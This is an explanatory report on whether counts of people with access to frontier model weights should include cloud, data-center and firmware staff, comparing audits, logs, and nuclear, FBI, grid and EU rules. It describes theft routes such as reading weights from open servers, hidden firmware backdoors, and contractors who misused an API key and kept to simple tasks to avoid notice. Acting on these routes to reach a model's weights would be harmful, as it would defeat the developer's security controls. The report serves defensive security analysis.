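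A firmware engineer at a chip maker is unlikely to be an Anthropic insider under any of the definitions in dispute. Even if "insider" included supplier staff, the engineer would count as a "basic" insider, a threat ASL-3 is meant to protect against. But a state is probably the most likely sponsor of an attack through signed firmware, and ASL-3 is not meant to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

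## What a developer can learn about another company's staff

An AI developer can look up its own employees in its personnel records and access systems. For technicians in a rented data center or a chip maker's firmware engineers, it has to rely mostly on what their employers agree to reveal. Any count that includes these workers depends on visibility, which is what a developer can learn by contract, log or audit about the outside staff who handle its weights. The usual tools for overseeing a supplier check procedures and don't count people.

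### Contract terms and the division of duties

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers in what they call a shared responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. A customer who rents a virtual machine secures its operating system, its data and its own users' accounts.

The split also determines which company hires, screens and supervises each worker. A developer can use it to work out which company employs the people at each layer of a server, and so whom to ask about them, but not how many there are. The provider may decline to give the number on the grounds that it has accepted responsibility for those workers.

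A developer can learn little about a cloud provider's staff from a standard contract. These contracts typically commit the provider to keeping data confidential, training its staff and reporting security breaches. They let the provider use subcontractors as long as it stays liable for them. The developer learns what the provider has promised about its workers as a group, and has a legal remedy if it finds out that the provider has broken a promise.

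A large developer could negotiate for a count, perhaps quarterly, of everyone who was able to log in to its servers, change their software or physically open them. The result would depend heavily on the contract's wording. Suppose 2,000 engineers at a cloud company can request access to any server in a region, and 25 of them normally look after the developer's machines. If the contract requires a count of "personnel with access", the provider could honestly report either figure. The developer could instead insist that only those 25 be allowed to request access, which would make the count small and accurate but might slow repairs when none of them is on duty.

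Anthropic, which rents more than a million of Amazon's chips, can ask Amazon for more than an ordinary customer can, but it also needs those chips, which limits its bargaining power. Cloud contracts are usually confidential, so the public might not know if Anthropic has negotiated terms like these.

Developers often have no contract with the companies whose staff are hardest to learn about. When a developer rents a server, the cloud company buys the drives and network cards, and any right to ask about the people who write the firmware for those parts belongs to the cloud company. The developer can only ask the cloud company to use that right on its behalf.

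### What a SOC 2 report covers

Customers who can't inspect a supplier themselves often rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

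The audited company describes its system and lists its controls, and the auditor tests the controls, usually on samples. To test a rule that every new employee must pass a background check, an auditor might pick 25 of the year's 400 new employees and look for records of their checks. Readers of the report learn the results for the sample, but they don't normally learn how many people can reach a given system, although the auditor may have seen the full list while choosing the sample.

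Most companies depend on suppliers, and a SOC 2 report can treat an important supplier in two ways:

- **Carve-out method.** The company names the supplier and describes the service, but leaves the supplier's controls out of the audit. It lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, such as guarding the data center. The auditor doesn't test these, though they may check that the company monitors the supplier, for instance by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year.
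- **Inclusive method.** The company's description covers the supplier's relevant controls as well, and the auditor tests both companies. The supplier has to cooperate and make its own written statement about its controls.

The carve-out method is much more common for cloud hosting. A hyperscaler with thousands of customers has little reason to take part in each customer's audit when it can give them all the same report.

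In a hypothetical example, a developer has 30 employees with access to its weights and runs its models at a cloud company where 900 people can log in to the servers or physically open them. The auditor samples the developer's access requests, finds that a second person approved each one, and issues a clean report. That year, the cloud company gave 40 of those 900 people access without screening them. Under the carve-out method, the developer's report is still clean and accurate, because the audit did not cover the cloud company's staff.

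Under the inclusive method, the auditor would have tested the cloud company's screening too. Even then, a random sample of 25 of the 900 people would miss all 40 unscreened ones about a third of the time.

The developer could read the cloud company's SOC 2 report to fill the gap. However, that report may carve out the landlord of a colocation site, whose report may carve out the firm that supplies the guards. The developer would need to get each report and check that the controls one company assumes are the ones the next company's auditor tested. The audit periods may not match either, and companies often cover the months in between with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed.

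Chip makers usually don't appear even as carve-outs. The carve-out method applies to suppliers whose controls the audited company needs to meet the audit criteria, and companies generally treat hardware makers as ordinary vendors.

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation among its certifications, along with two for ISO standards and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. It didn't state which systems the SOC 2 audit covered or how the auditor treated its cloud providers. Without those details, the attestation isn't evidence about staff at Amazon or Google.

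### Logs, inspections and lists of subcontractors

Access logs give a developer its closest view of another company's individual employees. An entry in Google's Access Transparency log, for example, usually gives the employee's country but not their name. A developer that finds 60 entries in a month therefore knows only that between 1 and 60 people accessed its data.

A provider could narrow this range, without naming anyone, by giving each employee a permanent code number in the log. The developer could then count distinct people, and would notice if one person accounted for 50 of the 60 entries. It still wouldn't know how many others were eligible for access but never asked for it.

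Badge records could provide a similar count for data centers by showing how many different badges opened a hall's door in a given month. But the company that employs the technicians also keeps the records, and Anthropic would have little means of checking them, as Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. A provider could send each entry to the developer as soon as it is made, so that nobody could quietly edit it later, but that wouldn't help if the provider never created the entry.

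A right to inspect lets the developer compare records that different teams keep. An inspector might find that the staff roster for a hall has 40 names and that 46 badges open its door. The six extra badges could belong to guards, or to former employees whose access was never removed. The comparison would give a fairly reliable count for one hall on one day, and the developer would have to repeat it elsewhere to get a total.

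Large cloud companies prefer to offer customers audit reports instead of data-center visits, which is reasonable because each visit puts another outsider near the servers. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing one inspector who reports to all of them.

Lists of subcontractors are the easiest of these tools for the public to see. Many software companies publish the names of firms that process customers' personal data, partly because European privacy law gives customers a say in who those firms are. An entry typically includes the firm's name, purpose and location. A reader can use the lists to count companies but not people. The lists can also leave out firms whose staff could reach model weights, because weights aren't normally treated as personal data. For example, a list could include the firm that sends the developer's emails but omit a contractor that repairs accelerators.

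### Anthropic's requirement for its partners

The "third-party environments" criterion in Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", which cover threat modeling, security frameworks and audits. The requirement also applies to models in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

The criterion requires documentation, but it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the documents, inspect a partner or find out how many of the partner's staff can reach the weights. The audit criterion is more demanding. It calls for plans, which Anthropic expects to include testing a sample of controls and bringing in expert attackers. On a strict reading, those plans should extend to the places where partners host Claude, but the audits and simulated attacks described in Anthropic's May 2025 report covered its own program.

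The criteria can't apply word for word to a partner. For example, the 5–10% target for security staff makes little sense for Amazon, where most employees work in warehouses and delivery. Anthropic asks its partners for "equivalent" controls and names nine of them. The table below shows how someone might check each one.

| Control that partners must implement | How Anthropic could check it | What a public reader could check |
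|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Partner's audit report, or a demonstration | General product documents |
| Role-based access | Ask for the roles and the number of people in each | General product documents |
| Multi-party code review | Independent design review | Published reviews, where they exist |
| Integrity verification | Attestation from the servers | Published reviews, where they exist |
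| Logical separation | Try to cross the boundary from its own account | Published reviews, where they exist |
| Insider threat protections | Partner's description; audit of screening records | Almost nothing |
| Audit logging | Ask a partner engineer to make a planned access and see whether an entry appears | Whether the product has such logs |
| Penetration testing | Read the testers' findings | Whether the partner says it does this |
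| Access approval for model deployments | Directly, if the requests come to Anthropic | Almost nothing |

Role-based access is the security control most likely to give a developer a headcount. A partner that assigns permissions by role can look up how many people hold each role, so Anthropic could ask for the figure without asking for names. The count would cover engineers with logins better than technicians, whose access depends on keys and badges.

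"Insider threat protections" matter most for Habryka's worry and are the hardest to assess. The phrase could mean background checks, software that looks for unusual employee behavior, or a rule that nobody works alone. An auditor can confirm that a partner has such a program, but a good program and a poor one could produce similar paperwork. The last control in the table is also ambiguous, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it or a manager at the partner approves the access.

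Anthropic can verify its safeguards against misuse more easily than it can verify Amazon's background checks. The deployment half of the ASL-3 standard has its own third-party criterion, and Anthropic says that it keeps its real-time filters for dangerous content consistent across environments. It could test that by sending prompts to Claude on Bedrock, as any customer can.

Anthropic may have done much of this checking privately, as Holden Karnofsky's 2025 comments implied. Readers of the May 2025 report can learn what Anthropic requires of its partners, but they have to trust that the partners comply.

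### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Department of Defense's cloud systems. This surprised the department, even though it has far more power over its suppliers than an AI developer does.

The department's rules restricted who could handle its sensitive data, and engineers in China didn't qualify. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer would describe the job, and an escort would enter the commands on the government system. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and one told ProPublica that they couldn't really tell whether the work was malicious. According to an escort, one contractor's team of about 50 people handled hundreds of these interactions each month.

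The arrangement had existed for about a decade. When ProPublica asked about it, a spokesperson for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, said nobody there seemed to know anything about it. The agency later said that escorts were used in some unclassified systems. Microsoft maintained it had disclosed the practice to the government. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted earlier in 2025. In it, Microsoft described escorted access for staff without clearances but didn't mention that any of them were foreign or in China.

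Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts. In August he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort program and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. The department then tightened its cloud rules to keep out personnel from countries it considers adversaries.

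ProPublica didn't report that the engineers had stolen anything, and the case didn't involve model weights. It is still a good test of how much a customer can learn about outside workers. The department had the security plan, the contract and the authority to demand more, but it apparently didn't ask the key question of where the engineers behind the escorts were.

The escort arrangement also shows how an accurate count can miss important people. The engineers in China had no logins to the government systems, so a list of accounts would have included the escorts but not the engineers. An AI developer could have the same problem if a cloud company's technician follows instructions from a remote specialist at a hardware maker. The access log would list the technician but might not list the specialist who chose the commands.

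### The data-labeling contractors

Anthropic also found out late that contractors at data-labeling vendors, the firms that supply human feedback on its models, were using those models without permission. Someone outside the company tipped it off in April 2026.

Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public. The key let them send prompts and read the answers, but not access the weights. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks.

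The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Once Anthropic found out, it contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same timeline. Anthropic evidently could stop the contractors but lost weeks because it didn't know about them.

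Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to the vendors. It later acknowledged that many vendors couldn't have screened out even fairly unsophisticated people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Its February Risk Report didn't include the platforms these workers used among its sources of risk. A count of outside staff made that month would probably have left these workers out too, even if it was meant to cover people with access to the models.

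On the same platforms, the setting that had switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for eleven months also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. So Anthropic had to use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review about 133 million past exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

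Anthropic could do this because it still had the transcripts. If a cloud company failed to log its engineers' access to a server, Anthropic would have no comparable record to search. Anthropic concluded from the failure that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Press reports from April describe what may be the same incident. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company was investigating reported access to Mythos Preview through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a contractor's worker who guessed where the model was online and shared it with a small group. The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building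 websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention. The Tom's Hardware article describes a guessed address, while the Risk Report describes a flaw and an API key, so they may cover different incidents or different parts of one.

According to Tom's Hardware, the group's guess relied on information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool. Anthropic could have had a complete list of its direct vendors, including Mercor, and still not known about LiteLLM.

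Anthropic has since asked more of some of its other partners. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026 after separate incidents in third-party environments, describes requests Anthropic made of every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic has more influence over these testers than over a company that supplies its computing power, because the testers depend on Anthropic for access.

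### What a developer can know about each group

A developer can learn less about outside staff the further they are from its own contracts. It can see some of what cloud engineers do, because the systems they use keep logs. Technicians leave badge records and repair tickets, which their employer holds. Firmware engineers may leave no record that a developer could ask for, apart from the signed release.

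The table assumes a developer with a large cloud contract. Some items in the third column may already be in private agreements.

| Outside staff | What a developer can know | What it could negotiate | What it cannot learn reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud engineers | The provider's published design, its audit results, and logged access to the developer's own account | The number eligible for access, a code number for each person in the logs, and the right to approve requests | Whether the provider left an access out of the log, or whether colleagues who approve each other's work are colluding |
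| Data-center technicians | Which company runs the site, and what auditors found about badges and screening | The number who may open its servers at each site, separate halls, and unannounced inspections | What someone did inside an open server when no camera or colleague was watching |
| Chip, server and firmware staff | Who made the main parts, and which firmware version a chip reports | How many people must approve a release, where the maker keeps the signing key, and how it screens staff | Everyone who contributed code, including former employees, and whether any of them hid a backdoor |

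## Rules that count or exempt outside staff

Police forces, electric utilities, nuclear plants and banks rely on other companies' workers, and their regulators have had to decide which of those workers to vet or list. These regulators use three approaches. Under a presence test, a worker counts if they can get near the protected thing without an escort. Under a usability test, a worker who can get hold of protected information counts only if they could also use it. Under a company register, the organization lists its suppliers instead of counting workers.

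Nobody wrote these rules for model weights, but an AI developer or regulator could borrow any of them.

### Unescorted presence

US nuclear plants vet people based on their physical access. Each plant's operator must run an access authorization program to show that everyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and unlikely to sabotage the plant. The program also applies to the operator's contractors, subcontractors and vendors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Access Authorization*.

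The regulation, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), covers anyone the licensee intends to give unescorted access to the plant's protected or vital areas. It also covers anyone whose duties let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A vendor's engineer can therefore count without visiting the plant. Only the licensee can grant unescorted access, so a vendor can't clear its own staff. A parallel rule for reactors licensed under a newer part of the code, also in the eCFR, adds controlled areas where the plant uses or stores licensed material.

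The licensee doesn't have to determine whether a particular electrician knows how to damage a reactor. That makes sense for sabotage, because someone next to a vital pump can do harm without understanding much about it, and nothing like encryption protects the pump from them.

Escorts are the main way to let people in without vetting them, but escorts help only if they can recognize a harmful act. Many of the "digital escorts" who supervised Microsoft's engineers in China couldn't recognize one.

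A list of everyone a plant had fingerprinted would also leave out some people who can enter. The fingerprinting rules, as reproduced on FindLaw, exempt NRC employees and contractors on official business, people responding to a site emergency, and some representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Information a worker can't use

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) bases its screening rule on both presence and encryption. Agencies must screen everyone who has "unescorted access to unencrypted CJI" (criminal justice information, such as criminal history records), normally with a national fingerprint check. A felony conviction usually rules a person out.

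To decide who has such access, an agency considers whether a person's physical or login access to a system gives them the "ability, right, or privilege to view, modify, or make use of unencrypted CJI". Because "ability" covers more than authorized access, an administrator with no permission to read the records would still count if their position made it possible.

The FBI illustrates the test with four examples:

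- A police department screens the IT administrators employed by its contractor and all its cleaners, because they can go unescorted into areas where the department processes records.
- An agency rents cloud servers and keeps sole access to the encryption keys. The cloud company's staff need no fingerprint checks.
- An agency uses a cloud platform to write software, and no records are involved. The platform's staff don't have access to CJI.
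- An agency buys a records system from a software company, which runs it on another company's cloud and holds the keys. The software company's staff with access need screening, but the cloud company's staff don't.

A cleaner at a police station therefore counts, because they may walk past an unlocked screen or a printed record. A technician who repairs the cloud servers doesn't, because they should find only encrypted data.

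In the software example, the company that runs the service counts because it holds the keys. Amazon's Bedrock team would be in a similar position if it could use the keys to the models it runs. If only the developer controlled the keys, the rented-server example would be a closer match.

AWS, which sells cloud services to police agencies, argues that the agencies should measure security by whether they have eliminated access to data, not by how many people they have fingerprinted. AWS has an obvious interest in sparing its staff from screening, but the argument is sound if the access really is gone, because checking the backgrounds of 3,000 people who can't read the data achieves little.

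Some states word the rule differently. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Personnel Security Requirements* include people with "only physical or logical access to devices that store, process or transmit unencrypted CJI". Under that wording, a technician who can touch a server while it processes unencrypted records would count, even if they couldn't extract any data from it.

The FBI also requires agencies to keep a list of the people they have authorized for unescorted access to unencrypted CJI, and to give state officials a current copy on request. Outside providers must report within 24 hours when a worker with a badge, credentials or system privileges leaves or changes jobs. An official could count the people on this list, but the count wouldn't include cloud staff the agency had decided were exempt.

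These details come from version 6.0 of the policy. Version 6.1 took effect on June 26, 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026). The bulletin lists no change to personnel screening, so the test is probably the same. (Texas DPS, the state's public safety department, dates the new version one day earlier.)

### "Obtain and use" on the electric grid

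The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes security standards for the grid, has a similar test in CIP-004-7. It applies to BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), which is non-public information about the grid's control systems that could help someone break into or misuse them.

Texas RE's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026), a presentation by the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, explains that under the standard, a person has access to BCSI only if they can both obtain it and use it. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse* (2022), a newsletter from another regional body, compares encrypted information to a locked car parked on the street, which a thief can tow away but can't drive without the keys.

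The standard took effect on January 1, 2024. According to Energy Central's *NERC CIP in the cloud*, the previous wording had effectively prohibited utilities from storing this information in the cloud. NERC's *2019-02 BCSI Comments Received* (2021) records that the drafters took the "two-pronged test" from existing guidance for auditors after companies raised concerns that the draft didn't include it.

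The rule for utilities is narrower than the FBI's because it covers "provisioned access", which utilities have to authorize, verify and revoke. Provisioned access results from "specific actions taken to provide" someone with the means of access, such as physical keys, user accounts or encryption keys, according to the definition Energy Central quotes. A technician who secretly attached a device to a server and read its memory might be able to obtain and use the information, but nobody would have provisioned that access. A list of people with provisioned access is therefore close to a list of people with authorized access, and it could leave out many with effective access.

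Utilities also feared that the wording would require them to authorize every relevant employee of a cloud software company by name, and that the company would have to repeat the process for each utility it served. Energy Central reports widespread dismay, because no provider seemed likely to agree.

NERC solved the problem by endorsing guidance called *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)*, under which a utility can submit as evidence a documented process for how the cloud provider authorizes its own staff. The utility can therefore show that it controls access without knowing how many of the provider's employees have it. An AI developer that asked a large cloud provider for names would probably meet the same resistance, and a regulator could settle for the same compromise.

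A newer version will eventually replace CIP-004-7. In March 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved 11 revised standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). CIP-004 is among them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says the revisions don't take effect until 2028.

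### Registers of companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of the companies that provide their information and communication technology (ICT) services and to record all their ICT contracts in it, according to A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* (2024). The duty has applied since January 17, 2025, the date given in Linklaters' *EU finalises DORA register rules* (2024).

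The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the templates, in which a financial firm ranks each supplier by its distance along the chain of contracts. A direct supplier has rank 1, and subcontractors have higher numbers. If a bank bought a records system from a software company that ran it on Amazon's cloud, the software company would be rank 1 and Amazon rank 2. A contractor that repaired Amazon's servers might be rank 3.

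The bank has to list only the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" services supporting its critical or important functions, such as a subcontractor whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. This rule works well for identifying companies whose failure would stop a bank from operating, but less well for identifying companies whose staff could commit theft. A bank might reasonably leave out a cleaning company because the service could run for a week without it, even if the cleaners were alone in the server hall every night.

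The templates record companies and contracts, including the annual cost of each contract and, for important services, when the supplier was last audited and how easily the bank could replace it. They don't have a column for the number of workers with access. Individuals appear only if they are in business as suppliers, so a self-employed consultant could have one row, the same as a cloud company with thousands of technicians.

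DORA's approach handles firmware better than the others do. Its definition of ICT services includes technical support that a hardware maker provides through firmware updates. A bank that bought servers with such support would have to list the maker, even if none of the maker's staff ever had access to the bank's data.

European supervisors also use the registers each year to identify which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector. A similar register for AI developers would show that several of them depend on the same cloud company or chip maker.

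### One technician under each test

Suppose a cloud company employs a technician who replaces failed parts and can enter a server hall without an escort, but has no login or decryption key. The table shows whether each rule, if applied to model weights, would count or exempt the technician, first if they replace only encrypted disks and then if they also open servers that are running a model.

| Rule | Replaces encrypted disks | Also opens servers running a model |
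|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Counts | Counts |
| FBI policy, in Georgia's wording | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| FBI policy | Doesn't count | Counts if opening the server makes it possible to read or use the weights |
| CIP-004-7 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count unless someone has provided the means to use the weights |
| DORA | Employer listed | Employer listed |

The answer under the nuclear rules assumes the developer treats the server hall as a protected area. If the developer treated only the locked racks as protected, it would count fewer people.

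These rules would give different counts for the earlier hypothetical developer, which had weights at 25 sites where 3,000 people could enter the halls and 375 could open the accelerator servers. The nuclear test would count up to 3,000 people, leaving out anyone who always had an escort. Georgia's wording would count at least the 375. The FBI's own wording could count anywhere from zero to 375, depending on whether a technician could read the weights from an open server. CIP-004-7 would count no one, and DORA would count one company, plus any subcontractors that met the threshold.

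The two usability tests work better for stored weights than for a running model, whose weights are decrypted in memory. The FBI's cloud examples depend on who has the keys, and don't cover what a cloud company's staff could do while a server processes decrypted records. A developer that relied on these examples alone could exempt too many people, even if it held the only key. It would do better to apply the underlying test of whether each group has the "ability" to use the weights, which would require evidence about memory encryption and host software as well as keys.

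A presence test instead counts too many people, since most of the 3,000 people in the halls couldn't get the weights without a lot of help. But its results are easier to check. An inspector can compare badge records with a list of vetted people, while confirming that someone can't use what they can reach requires a technical review.

The tests also differ on people who never enter a data center. A cloud engineer with remote administrative rights would count under the nuclear clause on electronic actions if its wording applied to weights. Under CIP-004-7, the engineer would count if the cloud company had given them the means to both obtain and use the weights. Both rules would probably leave out a firmware developer at a chip maker, but DORA might cover the developer's employer.

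### What AI rules require

Neither the EU's code of practice for AI companies nor California's frontier AI law requires a developer to report how many people can reach its weights. Both address outside staff, but in less detail than the sector rules do.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to its safety and security chapter sets out measures to protect model weights until the developer releases them for public download, so the measures would still cover a model that customers can use only through the developer's service.

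The appendix includes parts of all three tests. Developers should limit physical access to data centers to the people who need it, and inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. They should encrypt stored weights and use confidential computing where appropriate, so that fewer of the people who can reach the weights can use them. They should also keep a secure internal register of the devices and locations that hold the weights, but the register doesn't list the companies that own those devices and locations. A developer could use it to work out which outside companies to ask about their staff.

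The code's closest measure to a headcount calls for limiting the number of people who can work with the weights through an interface without extra protections. A developer can hardly limit this number without knowing it, but the code sets no maximum and doesn't require the developer to publish the figure. Another measure calls for an audit, at least every six months, of the software and people authorized to access the weights. That audit could miss a cloud technician who can access the weights in practice but isn't authorized to.

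The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control access to them. "Might reasonably obtain" is similar to the FBI's "ability", and could include people who lack permission for that access. It is less clear whether "contractors" includes a cloud company's employees, and Anthropic's policies are similarly unclear. Signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same objectives, so a developer might rely on its cloud company's own screening.

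California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The phrase covers a Google engineer whether or not the engineer counts as an Anthropic insider. The developer still decides what to write about such people, and a general statement about security could be enough to comply.

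SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An Amazon technician who noticed a colleague tampering with a server running Claude probably wouldn't qualify, though other laws might protect them. The law therefore doesn't encourage outside staff to report problems, even though they are among the people a developer should guard against.

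New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), but developers must register with the state from November 2026. Unlike DORA's registers, which list suppliers, New York's will list the developers. Amendments brought the act closer to California's approach, in which developers describe their own safeguards.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could make a developer's statements about outside staff more reliable. They would do so only if the developer makes such statements or the auditor is instructed to look beyond them. If a developer promises in its framework only to limit "access to model weights", the audit could leave out the cloud company's staff, as SOC 2 audits usually do. To get a headcount, a legislature would have to ask for one and say whom to include.

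The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The reported terms don't include a count of people with access to weights.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Google hosts Claude and Nvidia makes some of the chips that run it, so the accord's internal controls could cover some of the outside staff relevant to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which also host Claude, did not sign.

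## Should outside staff be counted, and how

The case for counting outside staff has three steps:

1. A weight-access count should show how many people could take the weights.
2. Some outside staff could take them.
3. So a count without outside staff understates the developer's exposure to theft.

The argument works only if "could" means the same thing in the first two steps. In a well-run system, hardly anyone can take the weights alone. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee needs a coworker to approve the request, and a technician may need an engineer's help to read a server's memory. A count that includes the employee can't leave out the technician just because the technician also needs a second person. The employee's task is easier, though, because an employee can get approval by giving a false reason, while the technician's accomplice has to agree to a crime.

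### Permission and ability

A developer might object that its count tracks who has permission to access the weights. It grants that permission, can withdraw it, and can look up everyone who has it, so a falling count means that it is trusting fewer people.

A count of people with permission to access the weights is a poor guide to who could steal them, because it includes some people who can't take the weights away and leaves out some who can. Readers still tend to treat a count as a measure of exposure, and the experts who told RAND that access should fall to the low tens of people were worried about theft.

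Anthropic's own warnings about insiders also focus on its employees. In October 2026 it told investors that insiders with access to its systems could threaten its proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. CBS News gives the examples of people who get a job at Anthropic under a false identity and employees who are pressured to share information. Both could happen just as easily at a cloud company or a repair contractor, where Anthropic doesn't do the hiring.

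Much of this objection disappears if the developer labels its number properly. "75 employees have permission to use the weights" can be true and useful, but "75 people have access to the weights" also implies that nobody else does, and the developer needs evidence for that.

### Technical barriers and the burden of proof

Technical barriers stop most outside staff, which is consistent with the second step, but people disagree about how many could still reach the weights. A commenter under Habryka's post cited Amazon's Nitro System as an example of how any competent cloud company works. The commenter wrote that operators can't get around the access controls even from inside a data hall, and that Habryka had confused being near a server with having access to it. Habryka replied that with unlimited physical access to a typical rack running Claude, a "mildly sophisticated" security team could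 read the weights unencrypted.

The published evidence falls between these positions, since university teams have broken server memory encryption but haven't extracted a frontier model's weights. It seems reasonable to assign most outside staff a small chance of success and a few, such as those who control keys or host software, a larger one.

Dave Kasten, another participant in the LessWrong discussions, challenged Habryka to name a class of attack, not just a type of attacker. He pointed out that customers routinely use cloud companies they can't fully verify and manage the risk with other controls, and he argued that Habryka had done no analysis to show that those controls were insufficient. As Kasten understood it, the weights run inside a locked-down environment, a dedicated security module supplies the keys only as needed, and the building's operator already guards against insiders.

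Habryka replied by describing a simple attack in which an Amazon executive goes to an inference server and tampers with the hardware to dump the weights. He offered a bet at 2:1 odds on what an independent expert would conclude about Anthropic's protection against it.

Kasten described the setup more optimistically than Anthropic did in 2025, when it said it still relied on its compute providers for physical security. But it was fair of him to ask for a specific attack, and the same request applies to anyone who argues for a large count. Habryka's guess of 2,000 to 3,000 people is weak evidence of risk unless someone explains how those people would steal the weights.

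A developer that leaves people out should also have to explain why, since it can ask its providers for evidence that outsiders can't get. Kasten said the risk would fall substantially if Anthropic were making a real effort to be confident in Amazon's controls on Amazon staff. A developer that had made this effort could show an auditor the results with little extra work.

Kasten also argued that the same companies run cloud services for the US government's Top Secret work, so they presumably have excellent protection against insiders. This argument is strong for Claude Gov, which runs in Amazon's classified clouds, but Habryka replied that most copies of Claude run in ordinary data centers. A company that can protect classified data has the skill to protect other data equally well, but it may not have spent the money to do so. Microsoft, for example, let engineers in China work through escorts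 on some of the Defense Department's unclassified systems, so its protections varied even for one customer.

### Whether a provider would steal from its customer

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubted that cloud executives had a motive to steal from a partner. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year ended in November 2026, but the forecast is hard to judge because a successful theft could have stayed secret.

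The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak rejected the idea outright in a Twitter argument that Habryka reproduced. He thought Microsoft would lose far more in market value if it got caught than it could gain from the theft. He added that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, perhaps under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, and that executives would go to prison. In his view, they wouldn't treat it as a business calculation at all.

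Habryka imagined a world in which 30% of Microsoft's stock price depended on having the best frontier model, a theft made Microsoft 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was under 10%. If "10% more likely" means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of Microsoft's market value. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay off if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. At a 50% chance, the threshold drops to 6%.

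The calculation depends mostly on how likely Microsoft is to get caught. A 10% chance looks too low, because many people would have to work with the stolen weights before the company could profit from them.

Habryka compared the situation to Volkswagen's, which fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. He thought Volkswagen had much less to gain than Microsoft would. The case shows that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under commercial pressure, but a single scandal doesn't show how often they do.

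Since that exchange, providers have come to depend much more on Anthropic's business. Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of computing deals within 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Some providers also own part of the company. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quote Amazon as reporting a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". If a theft came to light and hurt Anthropic, a provider that owned shares would lose money on them as well as losing business.

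Anthropic warned investors that major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The reported worry is that they will favor their own products on price, placement or computing capacity. NDTV Profit doesn't mention theft.

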